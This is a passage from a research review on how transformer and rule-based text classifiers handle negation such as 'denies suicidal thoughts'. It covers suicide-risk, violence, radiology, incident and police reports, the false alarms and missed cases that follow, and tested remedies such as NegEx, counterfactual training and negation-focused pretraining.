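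The state drifted back to the line over the next 5 to 10 words. The scope of negation in this network therefore depended largely on how many words had passed since the cue. This would explain errors when many words separate the cue from the keyword, although not in transformers, which have no such running state. Most of the network's accuracy also didn't depend on this mechanism. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each review, which separates "not" from the word it negates, accuracy fell by only about 4 points.

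Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, created NMoNLI, the set of negated inferences on which Tan and Blanco's BERT later scored 6%. The two sentences in each pair differ in one noun. Geiger et al.'s own BERT scored 2.2% on these pairs, against 94.4% on similar pairs without negation. Further training on negated pairs raised its score to 90.0%, measured on nouns that were not in that training, and barely affected its performance on ordinary inference.

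Geiger and colleagues then examined the retrained model by swapping vectors between examples. If BERT first works out how the two nouns relate and then reverses the answer when it finds "not", replacing the vector that holds the relation should change the answer in a predictable way. After about 7 million swaps at one position, they found four groups of 37 to 98 examples in which every swap had the predicted effect. By chance, one would expect no group larger than 20. The groups are small compared with the full set of 2,678 examples, but the researchers tested only one of 36 candidate positions this thoroughly, so the model may follow the rule more widely than they could show.

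### Whether classifiers also register the negation

The model that scored 2.2% would have been the ideal one to test for whether BERT registered negation but something else outweighed it. Geiger and colleagues ran their swaps only on the retrained model, and the failing model's labels can't distinguish this from ignoring "not" altogether. A classifier would get nearly every negated pair wrong if it ignored "not", but also if "not" moved every score only halfway to the threshold.

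The best evidence on failing classifiers suggests that some fail because they hardly represent the effect of negation at all. In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) probed popular inference classifiers for information about whether a context reverses entailment, as "not" does. This information was notably weak, even in models with high benchmark scores, and stronger in models that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle such cases. The evidence is not conclusive, because a network may store the information in a form the probe cannot read.

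The later-layer shortcut in language models may also not survive fine-tuning. It developed in pretraining and promotes particular next words, but a classifier replaces the final step of next-word prediction with a new head. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) cites a 2019 study by Kovaleva and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning changes the attention heads in BERT's last two layers the most. Those changes could remove an old shortcut or create a new one from "suicidal" to "high risk". The findings of Zhou and colleagues apply more directly to a language model that a developer prompts for a label. However, they tested only small models without instruction tuning, and only explicit cues such as "not", not forms such as "unhappy" and "nobody".

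The "registered but outweighed" explanation is therefore well supported for small language models that complete sentences, but unproven for fine-tuned classifiers. One could test it on the classifier that scores 3.0 for "has suicidal thoughts", 2.6 for "denies suicidal thoughts" and −1.0 for a note that mentions neither. The test could start by disabling attention in the classifier's later layers, using one set of notes to choose the layers and another to measure the effect. If the score for the denial then drops towards −1.0 while the score for the affirmation stays near 3.0, the classifier had registered the negation and later attention had outweighed it.

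If the denial's score stays near 2.6, one can copy the vector for "suicidal" from the denial into the affirmation, one layer at a time. If the affirmation's score then falls well below 2.6 at some layer, that would mean the vector carries the negation and another part of the note hides its effect. If the score stays between 2.6 and 3.0 at every layer, the classifier has probably never combined the two words, at least not at that position. Both steps need the usual control notes, in which "denies" applies to something harmless.

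## Classifiers that assess risk from narrative reports

People who write narrative reports record absences as well as events. A doctor who suspects a stroke notes "no facial droop, no slurred speech" because each absent sign makes a stroke less likely and the next doctor needs to know that someone checked. Clinicians call these entries pertinent negatives. An accident investigator writes that nobody was injured and that the fuel did not ignite, and a police officer writes that there were no weapons in the house. Each of these statements uses alarming words to report that something was absent or did not happen.

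Routine questions add more negations. Where a hospital requires staff to ask every patient about suicidal thoughts, a note about a sprained ankle can contain the word "suicidal". *Before the Labels* points out that institutional requirements and risk-management practices shape clinical notes alongside what the patient reports. It also cites research by McCabe and colleagues, which found that some of the ways professionals ask about suicide may invite a denial. Whether a note records "denies" therefore depends partly on how the question was phrased.

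How much a classifier should discount a negated word also depends on who is denying what. "No assault took place" should cancel most of the effect of "assault", but "the suspect denies the assault" should cancel very little, since guilty and innocent suspects both deny accusations. A classifier for police reports that learned the meaning of "denies" from hospital notes could miss real assaults.

### How a dataset limits what a model can learn

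Two detectors found negation at rates of 6.3% and 7.6% in 15,585 passages from ScAN, a collection of hospital notes annotated for suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts. Rawat and colleagues built ScAN in 2022, starting with hospital stays that had diagnosis codes for suicide or overdose. One trained annotator marked the relevant passages, and a physician reviewed 330 of the 12,759 notes.

This selection leaves out most routine denials. A patient with a sprained ankle who says no when asked about suicide is not in the collection, because that hospital stay has no suicide-related code. *Before the Labels* cites an estimate that the codes capture only about 3% of cases of suicidal thoughts and 19% of suicide attempts. A classifier trained on ScAN and used across a whole hospital would probably process far more denials than its training data contained.

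Negation is also spread very unevenly within the collection. The table is based on the simpler detector, which looks for seven negation words near the passage. The last figure is calculated from the study's breakdown by category.

| Subject of the passage | Label | Number of passages | With a negation word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | absent | 554 | 65.2% |
| Suicidal thoughts | present | 897 | 7.0% |
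| Suicide attempt | unsure | 2,237 | 6.8% |
| Suicide attempt | all others | 11,811 | 3.0% |

For suicidal thoughts, a model can do well using the negation word alone. Labelling a passage "absent" if it contains one of the seven words, and "present" otherwise, would be right for about 82% of the 1,451 passages with either label, compared with 62% for always answering "present". The rule works because every passage already concerns suicidal thoughts, so the keyword doesn't help distinguish the labels and a negation word is strong evidence for "absent". A model that learned this rule would mislabel "has suicidal thoughts, denies alcohol use" as "absent".

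For suicide attempts, so few passages in the same collection contain negation that training on them does little to teach a model to handle it. The same dataset can therefore lead models to give negation too much weight in one task and ignore it in another.

ConText, the more careful detector, estimates the scope of each negation but predicts the labels for suicidal thoughts less well than word matching does. It found negation in 57.2% of the "absent" passages and 11.8% of the "present" ones, so the same rule would be right about 76% of the time. Either ConText made many mistakes on these notes, or some of the words that predict the label do not directly negate the suicidal thoughts. Both detectors also found no negation in at least a third of the "absent" passages, where the writer may have expressed the absence another way.

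The type of note also affects how much negation the training data contains. Word matching found negation in 12.8% of passages from sections on the history of the present illness, but in only 1.5% of those from discharge summaries. A training set drawn only from discharge summaries would therefore contain about an eighth as many negations per passage.

ScANER, the classifier that accompanies ScAN, merges "unsure" attempts with "negative" ones after annotation, so "this was not a suicide attempt" and "unclear whether she meant to take so many tablets" get the same label. Even a model that read every negation correctly would learn from these labels to treat unresolved cases as negative. *Before the Labels* predicts that the merger will make classifiers less reliable on ambiguous cases, but the study trained no classifier, so this remains untested.

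### Health records

The most encouraging evidence comes from radiology. In *Explaining transformer-based classification of radiology reports*, Courtman, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2026) wanted to exclude scans with confounding diseases from a study of Parkinson's disease. Two radiologists labelled 2,038 head MRI reports as normal, abnormal or lacking enough information, and separately labelled them for small vessel disease, a common condition of the brain's small arteries. The researchers fine-tuned RadBERT, a transformer pretrained on four million medical reports, and tested it on 408 reports held back from training.

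The models averaged an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.98 for abnormality and 0.99 for small vessel disease. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text from a class scores higher for that class than a randomly chosen text from outside it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution to a model's output, ranked "No" among the most informative words for both "normal" and "no small vessel disease".

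Courtman and colleagues take this ranking as evidence that the models are sensitive to negation. The models are certainly sensitive to the word "No", but normal reports mostly state what is absent, so a model could learn to associate the word with normality without identifying what it negates. That explanation fits one of the paper's examples, in which the models labelled an abnormal report normal, apparently because they applied the "No" in its first sentence to the second as well.

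The accuracy is better evidence than the SHAP ranking. Radiologists list absences in abnormal reports too, as in "no haemorrhage, but extensive small vessel disease", and a model that treated every "No" as a sign of a normal report would get many of these wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on how many abnormal reports contain a negation, which the study does not count. A more direct test would add "No skull fracture." as a separate sentence to abnormal reports and measure whether the model becomes more likely to classify them as normal.

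In messages from young people in crisis, by contrast, SHAP associated negation itself with suicidal thoughts, along with references to oneself and expressions of low self-esteem. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) used 1,348 chat sessions from krisenchat, a German helpline for people up to 25. The classifier passed each message through XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, and fed the results in order into an LSTM. It sorted sessions into three classes: not suicidal, suicidal thoughts, and "advanced suicidal engagement", which covers specific methods, intent or attempts. Its accuracy was 79% and its average AUC 0.89.

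The difference from radiology is probably due to who is writing. A clinician uses "no" and "denies" to record that a danger is absent, whereas a young person in distress uses negation to express that distress, as in "I can't calm down" or "I don't know how to live without him". A classifier that learned a fixed weight for negation words from one kind of text would be wrong on the other, even if both used the same vocabulary.

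Both kinds of negation can occur in one conversation. To protect users' privacy, Thomas and colleagues illustrate their explanations with invented sessions, and the one for advanced suicidal engagement includes "No, I don't have a specific Plan". Under their definitions, such a denial should count towards the less severe of the two suicidal classes. The classifier separated these two classes poorly. It correctly classified all the sessions that were not suicidal, but only 65% of those with suicidal thoughts and 72% of those with advanced engagement. Misread denials may have caused some of these errors, but the study did not test this. Thomas and colleagues also caution that explanations based on single tokens may miss effects that depend on word order.

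The high score on non-suicidal sessions is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers took the suicidal sessions from those that counsellors had marked as involving suicidal thoughts. They took the others from conversations on different topics, which they checked by hand for suicidal content. If few of these conversations mention suicide, even to deny it, a model could separate the two groups by keyword.

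Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, tried to predict from clinical notes which US veterans would die by suicide, a much harder task. They compared 4,584 veterans who had died with 22,657 living controls. Text alone gave AUCs between 0.51 and 0.64, and adding patient characteristics such as age, diagnoses and medication raised the best result to 0.75.

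These weak results provide little evidence about negation, because they measure how well notes predict a rare future event, not how accurately the model interpreted the notes. The controls also had risk scores similar to those of the patients who died, according to the veterans' health service's model, so many of their notes probably mention suicide too. The researchers left out notes from the six days before death, which might have contained the plainest statements.

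Two details of the method bear on negation. The researchers removed frequent function words such as "the" and "was", but do not list them all, so they may have removed "no" and "not" too. ("None" remained, since it appears among the most important words for one model.) They also averaged the vectors of all the words in a note, so a denial could affect the prediction only through small changes in that average. Because they did not fine-tune the transformers, the transformers were not trained to make those changes larger.

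The word rankings include "suicide" and "attempt", but cannot show how the model treated denials of either. The ranking measures how far a word's vector differs from the note's average vector in the dimensions that most affect the prediction. It does not indicate whether the word raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### A stop-word list that contains "not"

*Making sense of violence risk predictions using clinical notes* (Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues, 2020) almost certainly removed common negation words from its text before classification. The study used Dutch notes from 4,280 periods of admission to a psychiatric ward in Utrecht, 425 of which were followed by a violent incident within four weeks. It converted each set of notes into numbers, either with a method that learns one vector per document or by measuring how much each of 25 topics appeared. It then predicted violence with two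 older kinds of classifier, a support vector machine and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The AUC was about 0.79 in every version.

Before any of this, they deleted every word on the default Dutch stop-word list in NLTK, a popular software library. According to Docs.rs' *stop-words 0.10.0*, NLTK's lists came from a copy of the lists made for Snowball, a text-processing project. Its notes mention later changes to several languages, but not to Dutch. Snowball's *A Dutch stop word list* contains "niet" (not), "geen" (no or none), "zonder" (without) and "niets" (nothing), and also "maar" (but), which often marks where a negation ends.

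If NLTK's version of the list matches, "niet agressief" and "agressief" became the same input, so the classifier could not detect these cues. The researchers also removed non-alphanumeric characters, including any minus signs that marked absent symptoms. Verbs such as "ontkent" (denies) are not on the list, so some negation survived.

Restoring "niet" might not have made the predictions much better. The most useful features in the random forests included the patient's age and the length of the notes, which have nothing to do with negation. Staff may also mention aggression mainly when they are already worried, in which case even a note that the patient was not aggressive could be a sign of risk. Mosteiro and colleagues could have tested whether negation words improve the predictions by training the same classifiers with those words left in.

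None of the four studies that trained classifiers on health text compared affirmed and negated versions of the same report. The closest direct evidence is the Dutch study of medical terms, in which a transformer learned negation from clinical notes because it needed negation to predict the labels. Negation is much less necessary for predicting a single label for a whole note.

### Incident, accident and police reports

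Four studies apply similar models to reports of incidents and accidents rather than ordinary patient records. *Transformer Models Enhance Explainable Risk Categorization of Incidents Compared to TF-IDF Baselines* (2025) sorts incident reports from a German hospital by type, and *Deep Learning Approaches for Classifying Aviation Safety Incidents* (2025) grades Australian aviation reports by injury severity. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (Yapi, Latouche and colleagues, 2026) divides French accounts of workplace accidents into short segments and labels the role of each. *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* (2025) identifies the relationship between victim and suspect from British police officers' notes.

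| Reports | Classes | Best model and result | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 617 hospital incidents | organisation, treatment, documentation, consent | German BERT: accuracy 75%, average F1 0.44 | Weighted word counts: accuracy 75%, average F1 0.35 |
| 53,273 aviation incidents | no injury, minor, serious, fatal | BERT: accuracy 1.00 | LSTM: accuracy 0.990 |
| 42,244 segments of construction accidents, used for training | situation, unfavourable condition, event, consequence | Fine-tuned transformer: average accuracy across classes about 86% | Weighted word counts: 75% |
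| 12,486 domestic-abuse incidents | ex-partner, current partner, family | DistilBERT: precision 83%, recall 82% | Keyword rules: precision 70%, recall 64% |

Only the aviation study's classifier predicts severity. The other three studies show whether classifiers can extract facts from such reports, which is only part of assessing risk.

BERT graded injuries perfectly in the aviation study, which suggests that it can distinguish "no injuries" from "injuries" but does not establish it. The researchers do not report how many summaries contain a negated injury, and most of the reports involve no injury at all. They also removed stop words using a list that they adapted to aviation and did not publish. If "no" was on the list, BERT must have used other clues, such as "fractured" or "hospital" in the reports with injuries.

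A score of 1.00 on about 10,650 test reports also needs explaining. Rounding could hide up to 53 errors, and accuracy fell to 97.6% after two more passes through the training data, a drop the researchers attribute to possible overfitting. Near-identical reports in the training and test sets could also produce such a score, so one would want to rule that out before concluding anything about language. The LSTM was 99.0% accurate overall, but its F1 for minor injuries was only 0.73, which shows that high overall accuracy can hide weak performance on one class.

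In the hospital reports, the word-count model gave "without" a high weight as a sign of an organisational problem. The researchers suggest that this came from repeated phrases such as "without central monitoring", where the negation describes a hazard because the missing thing is a safeguard. The word "not" was also among the leading SHAP tokens for documentation problems. The researchers connect this with sentences in which staff admit an omission, such as "I didn't check the sensor in time". With only 31 documentation reports, that pattern could easily be due to chance. BERT was no more accurate than the word-count model, and always answering "organisation" would have been right for 72% of the reports.

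In the workplace study, some labels depend on whether a report says something was missing. A machine in use is labelled as part of the work situation, but a machine "lacking protection" is labelled as an unfavourable condition. Two experts labelled every segment independently and agreed on 89% to 94% of them, depending on the collection, so the distinction is clear enough for people to apply. A fine-tuned transformer was about 11 points more accurate than a classifier based on word counts, while the same transformer without fine-tuning was only about 2 points more accurate. This suggests that a model needs training on the task to use context well, although the averages cover all kinds of wording, not just absences.

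Police notes contain phrases that work much like negation. In "ex-partner" or "her partner, who she used to live with", a few letters or words show that the person is no longer a partner. DistilBERT identified ex-partners with 85% precision but current partners with only 73%. Many of the errors came from notes that did not say whether the relationship had ended, and in some of those cases no reader could have known.

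The hospital, aviation and police studies report no minimal pairs. The classifiers' developers could create them easily, because the reports are short (the police notes average 46 words) and the facts are concrete. Changing "no injuries" to "two injuries" in a few hundred aviation summaries would show whether the "no" affects the classifier's prediction.

### What negation blindness does to a caseload

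A hypothetical caseload of 10,000 reports shows why this test matters. Of these, 200 are high-risk, and a classifier catches 180 of them. Another 980 are not high-risk but contain a negated risk term, such as "denies suicidal thoughts". To isolate the effect of negation, assume the classifier makes no mistakes on the remaining 8,820. The table compares a version that flags 80% of the negated reports with one that flags 10%.

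| | Flags 80% of negated reports | Flags 10% of negated reports |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk reports caught | 180 | 180 |
| False alarms | 784 | 98 |
| Reports to review | 964 | 278 |
| Precision | 19% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.0% | 98.8% |
| Average of accuracy on high-risk and other reports | 91.0% | 94.5% |

Precision is the proportion of flagged reports that are high-risk. Reviewers read more than five flagged reports for each high-risk one with the first classifier, and about one and a half with the second. The last two rows barely reflect this difference, because the first classifier's 784 false alarms are only 8% of the 9,800 reports that are not high-risk. A developer who published only those two rows could describe either classifier as excellent.

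Mosteiro and colleagues make the same point about their own results. They reported an AUC of 0.79, but only a tenth of their admission periods led to violence, so they also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. It was about 0.3, compared with 0.1 for guessing.

The invented figures exaggerate the contrast because they include only false alarms caused by negation. If both classifiers also wrongly flag 1% of the remaining 8,820 reports, their precision falls to 17% and 49%. The frequency of denials matters as much as the classifier's blindness to them. If only 98 of the other reports contained a negated term, flagging 80% of them would produce about 78 false alarms, and precision would be 70%. The same classifier could therefore work acceptably on discharge summaries but overwhelm staff with false alarms at a clinic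 that asks everyone about suicide.

When a classifier is almost completely blind to negation, it gives denials and admissions nearly the same scores, so raising the threshold does little to improve precision. A threshold high enough to remove half of the false alarms would also remove about half of the real cases. That would leave 90 high-risk reports among 482 flagged ones, and precision would still be 19%.

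Letting the classifier abstain when it is unsure has a similar limit. *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* withheld the least confident 40% of predictions, which raised DistilBERT's precision on current partners from 73% to 91%. This helps with ambiguous notes. But a classifier that scores "denies suicidal thoughts" at 2.6 gives a probability of 93%, so its wrong answer would pass even a strict 90% confidence threshold, and no human would be asked to check the classification itself.

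### Risks that a report states through negation

The opposite error is to miss a danger that the report expresses through negation, such as "was not wearing a harness" or "does not feel safe at home". This error produces fewer alarms and is harder to notice. A classifier can make it by ignoring the negation or because it has learned to treat negation words as signs of low risk.

Suppose that 30 of the 200 high-risk reports state the danger only in this way, and the classifier misses 24 of them. If it catches all the other 170, it finds 176 of the 200, a recall of 88%. The 24 misses lower overall accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A developer would probably consider that recall good and might never learn that the misses were concentrated in one kind of sentence.

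Reviewers cannot correct this error during normal review, because they see only the reports that the classifier flags. They notice a false alarm within minutes of opening the report, but they find a missed case only if something goes wrong later or someone samples the unflagged reports. The 24 missed reports are among more than 9,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 0.5 missed cases on average. Searching the unflagged reports for phrases such as "not wearing", "without" and "failed to" would be far more efficient.

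In the radiology example, the classifier seems to have applied "No" to the next sentence as well, and so treated an abnormal scan as normal. The result was one unsuitable scan in a research dataset, but the same mistake could delay a diagnosis in a system that decides which scans a specialist should look at first. Training a model to give more weight to "no" would reduce false alarms on denials, but could cause more misses like this one unless the model also learned what the word negates.

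A classifier that reads a denial correctly can still miss a person at risk, because a recorded denial does not establish that the person is safe. For screening, it may be safer for "denies suicidal thoughts" to leave the risk score where it would be without the phrase, rather than lower it.

### Reviewers and the people in the reports

None of the studies cited here measured how reviewers respond to false alarms caused by negation, so the likely effects have to be inferred. At ten minutes per report, the 964 flagged reports in the invented caseload take 161 hours and the 278 take 46. But a reviewer who immediately sees the words "denies suicidal thoughts" may need only a minute to dismiss the alarm, which would reduce the totals to 43 and 32 hours. Much of the reviewing time therefore depends on whether the software shows the right sentence.

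An alert reviewer can correct a predictable error more easily than a random one, but can also overcorrect it more easily. When four out of five alarms are false, and most of those contain a denial, reviewers may start to dismiss any report in which they notice "denies". Some real cases contain the word too, as in "denies suicidal thoughts but has written farewell letters to her children". If this habit led reviewers to dismiss one in ten of the 180 real cases, they would miss 18 people whom the classifier had flagged.

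Word-level explanations could increase or reduce these problems. Courtman and colleagues argue that highlighting the words behind each prediction helps people trust the model and analyze its errors. But a highlighted "No" could give a radiologist false confidence in the model, and a highlighted "suicidal" could make a harmless denial look more alarming. *Transformer Models Enhance Explainable Risk Categorization of Incidents Compared to TF-IDF Baselines* recommends testing with risk managers whether such explanations improve their decisions. It seems right to establish that they help before using them to build trust.

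Errors also affect the people described in the reports. A false flag for suicide risk might lead to an unwanted welfare check, and a false flag for violence might lead staff to watch or restrict a patient who has done nothing. Mosteiro and colleagues consider missing a violent incident worse than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable for staff safety, but a wrongly flagged patient may disagree. In police work, a wrong label can misdirect the protection a victim receives.

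These harms are greatest for the people whom professionals question most often. Someone with a psychiatric history may deny suicidal thoughts at every appointment, and each denial could trigger a false alarm. If a classifier flagged 10% of denials independently, a patient with five such notes would have a 41% chance of at least one false flag. Errors on similar sentences are unlikely to be independent, so in practice some patients would be flagged repeatedly and others never, because of how their clinicians write.

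Developers often lack the data to check whether some groups are affected more than others. In the ScAN admissions that *Before the Labels* could match to patient records, no ethnic group other than White had more than 22 admissions. The police data had the same weakness, with most victims recorded as White and an unknown number of missing entries. If officers or clinicians write about groups differently, including how often they record a denial, this could lead to unequal numbers of false alarms that developers could not detect with either dataset.

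## Which repairs have been tested

A developer whose classifier flags denials can detect negations in a separate step, retrain the classifier, or replace it with a prompted language model. Researchers have tested all three, though seldom on risk reports. Their results also help explain the problem. For example, if new training data alone fixes a model, its architecture was not the cause.

### Marking negations before classification

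The oldest approach leaves the classifier unchanged and uses rules to find negated terms. NegEx, by Chapman and colleagues, relies on a list of negation cues and a limit on distance. Its original version allows up to five words between a cue and a medical term, counting a term such as "chest pain" as one word. In the sentence "The patient denies chest pain, palpitations, drug use, recent self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but her brother attempted suicide," it therefore marks everything up to "self-harm" as negated but does not reach "suicidal thoughts".

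ConText, which extends NegEx, applies "denies" to every term up to the word "but", so it marks the suicidal thoughts as negated too. It also checks whose condition the text describes, and assigns the suicide attempt to the brother. Both tools recognise cues that follow a term, as in "suicidal ideation was ruled out", and list phrases such as "no change" that only look like negations of a finding.

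The developer can then delete the negated terms or pass the marks to the classifier as extra input. Deletion brings the share of effect retained to about 0 whatever the classifier has learned, but it also discards useful information when the absence of something matters, as in "no pulse".

*Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* compared four detectors on 6,000 radiology reports from a Taiwanese hospital group: NegEx; NegBio, which analyses grammar; NegBERT; and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT trained on a radiologist's markings. The group's software highlights alarming words such as "tumor" and "fracture", but about 39% of these words were in statements that ruled the finding out or had no bearing on it. For "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), the figure was 76%.

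| Detector | F1 before tuning to the hospital | F1 after tuning | Real findings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx | 0.889 | 0.921 | 95.9% |
| NegBio | 0.587 | 0.826 | 95.8% |
| NegBERT | 0.393 | 0.981 | 99.8% |
| ALBERT | not applicable | 0.991 | 99.7% |

As the last column shows, NegEx removed about one real finding in 24, and ALBERT about one in 300. NegEx also handled statements such as "acute infarct cannot be ruled out" poorly, where two negative expressions leave the finding possible. In 37 of its 87 errors after tuning, NegEx wrongly dismissed a keyword in a speculative statement. Another 21 errors came from cues it failed to recognise.

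Results from the two transformers support the view that training data is the main cause of negation blindness. NegBERT improved greatly after training on local reports. ALBERT probably did more than memorise phrases like "no fracture", because its training reports came from searches for words such as "fracture" and its test reports from searches for others such as "tumor". However, some training reports may have mentioned tumors too. "No", "without", "not" or "none" began 95% of the negations expressed in ordinary words, so the study provides less evidence about unfamiliar cues such as "free of", which could still cause errors.

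Marking thousands of reports by hand is expensive. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models to delete the negated statements from the same 6,000 reports, then used the deletions as labels to train small transformers. With labels from GPT-5.3 Chat, ALBERT reached an F1 of 0.972, compared with 0.977 for human labels chosen by the same random sampling. The best small detector trained on human labels reached 0.985. Labelling the 4,200 training reports cost about $76 in model fees and took 6 to 12 hours of work on the prompt. An expert would have needed 63 to 126 hours to label them by hand.

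The averages don't show that BERT missed many negations written as symbols, as in "(–) metastasis", when it was trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels. It caught 66% of them, compared with 97% when it was trained on human labels. GPT-5.3 Chat itself caught 97%, so a small model can evidently fail to learn an ability that its teacher has. Weng and colleagues also examined 29 keywords that ALBERT classified correctly when trained on human labels but misclassified when trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake on 13 of them. Of the other 16 errors, 11 removed a keyword that should have stayed, which in a hospital could hide a real finding.

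Neither study fed the filtered reports to a risk classifier, so the effect on risk predictions remains unmeasured.

### A wrapper that reverses toxicity scores

Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, tried to correct a classifier's output instead of its input. They built a wrapper around Perspective, the moderation service that flagged nearly all negated hate in HateCheck. The wrapper splits a comment into negated and other segments and sends each one to Perspective for a score from 0 to 1. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, the wrapper subtracts its score from 1. It then averages the scores, weighting each by the number of words in its segment.

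Alexiou and Mertoguno's example is a comment about climate change that ends "If you think differently you are not an idiot". Perspective gives the whole comment a score of 0.8. The segment "not an idiot" scores 0.932, which the wrapper reverses to 0.068, and the comment's final score is 0.107. Averaging the segment scores without reversing any of them gives 0.198, which is also well below the 0.5 threshold. Averaging alone is enough here because the insult takes up only three of the comment's 21 words. Alexiou and Mertoguno left the averaging-only version out of their main test because it only redistributes the scores.

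The test used 800 comments, in two sets, with "not" inserted before the most toxic words. A non-toxic rating counted as correct. Perspective alone rated about 0.3% of the comments non-toxic, while the wrapper did so for 82% of one set and 87% of the other. A version that reversed the scores but added up the segments instead of averaging them reached 58% and 59%, so much of the gain came from averaging. A different design, which replaces negated words with antonyms from a thesaurus, reached only 37% to 42%, partly because many insults have no antonym.

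The main test included no ordinary toxic comments, and "non-toxic" was always the right answer, so a filter that called every comment safe would have scored 100%. That answer is doubtful for some comments, because inserting "not" before the worst words can leave other abuse in place. The wrapper could also easily fail on hate that depends on negation. If Perspective correctly gives "not deserve to live" a score of 0.9, the wrapper changes it to 0.1.

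### Training on edited pairs

Another repair trains the classifier on pairs of texts that differ only in what should change the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible. Details that both versions share, such as the film's genre, don't help a classifier trained on both to predict the label.

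An LSTM trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of other originals correctly, but only 55.7% of edited ones. Training it on both kinds raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. BERT had less trouble with edited reviews even before training on them. These results show little about negation specifically, because the eight common types of edit that Kaushik and colleagues list for reviews include sarcasm, qualifiers and changed star ratings, but no separate category for adding "not".

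Some of the benefit of training on edited examples may come from having more text. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited inference examples were no more helpful on new kinds of data than a similar number of ordinary examples. The edited examples could also make models less robust on deliberately difficult cases.

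Training on one type of edit may also fail to help with others. Joshi and He tested this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) with yes/no questions about short passages. A model trained on 9,427 examples, including 683 edits involving negation, was right on 72.9% of new negation edits and 62% to 67% of three other types. The types may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough measure of how well the learning transferred. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) found better transfer in question answering, where training on either of two kinds of change improved results on the other.

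Pairs such as "reports suicidal thoughts" and "denies suicidal thoughts" would be easy to write for a risk classifier. Training on opposites appeared to help the chest X-ray model with "no effusion", but these experiments do not show that a classifier trained on "denies" would also interpret "free of suicidal thoughts" correctly.

### Training on the test suite

An obvious remedy for a model that fails HateCheck is to fine-tune it on HateCheck. Luz de Araujo and Roth did this with BERT in *Checking HateCheck* (2022), withholding some of the tests from training to find out what the model had learned. When they withheld one test at a time, average accuracy on the withheld tests still rose. In these runs, a model that had never trained on negated hate could still train on the other negation test, hate expressed by negating something positive. When they withheld whole classes of tests, such as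 both negation tests, average accuracy on the withheld classes fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

These averages cover all of HateCheck, so the result for negation alone could differ. They still suggest that the model learned little beyond patterns close to its training examples. Its performance on real tweets also fell. One tweet was a harmless request for a scholarship, typed with spaces between the letters. The probability BERT gave the correct label fell from 98% before the extra training to 1% afterwards. Every HateCheck case with unusual spelling is hateful, and BERT had apparently learned to treat such spelling as a sign of hate.

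Mixing the test cases with ordinary training data prevents most of this damage. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, repeated the experiment with CheckList's tests. BERT's accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell from 91.7% to 82.3% after further training on the tests alone, but only to 90.8% with a mixture. With the mixture, the average pass rate on the sentiment tests rose from about 61% to 97% when BERT had trained on similar cases, and to 72% when that class of test was withheld from training. These pass rates are calculated from the paper's combined scores. In reading comprehension, however, the combined score for withheld classes fell below that of the original model.

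A developer who trains on minimal pairs therefore needs to test on other minimal pairs, with different cues and sentence structures. Otherwise, the 97% would make the repair look nearly complete.

### Pretraining on negation

A developer can also train the pretrained model further before fine-tuning it. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (*Understanding by Understanding Not*, 2021) trained BERT on statements followed by their negations, such as "Humans have a rational soul" and "Humans do not have a rational soul". They hid the last word of the second sentence and penalised BERT for predicting "soul". The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that BERT gives to the word, so it is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1. In other examples, the second sentence repeated the first, and the training kept BERT's predictions close to the original ones.

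The resulting model, BERTNOT, had an error rate of 4% on gap-filling statements such as "iOS is not developed by ___", down from 9%, while accuracy on the affirmative versions stayed the same. Much of the benefit disappeared after fine-tuning on inference. Accuracy on new negated pairs rose from 65.5% to 74.5% for RTE, but for two far larger datasets it rose only from 44.2% to 46.0% (SNLI) and from 60.6% to 60.9% (MNLI). A model that always answered "no entailment" would score higher than 74.5% on the RTE pairs.

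Mixing the negation exercise into fine-tuning did not help. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on so many examples made the model forget what it had learned about negation. If they are right, a developer cannot expect a better pretrained model to make up for task data in which the correct answer rarely depends on negation. *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (2022) reports better results than BERTNOT on the negated SNLI and MNLI pairs after training BERT on definitions, many of which contain negations.

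Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used a different training task, in which the model judges whether one sentence could follow another. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the right continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the wrong one is "It displayed some images". Software creates the wrong continuations by adding or removing a negation, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

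Rezaei and Blanco's training exercise raised the smaller RoBERTa model's accuracy on CondaQA from 48.2% to 57.3%. The share of questions it answered correctly for every version of a passage rose from 2.4% to 17.6%. The training sentences used only "not", "n't" and "never", whereas CondaQA contains over 200 cues, so some of the benefit probably carried over to other cues. Results by cue would show whether it did, but Rezaei and Blanco do not report them.

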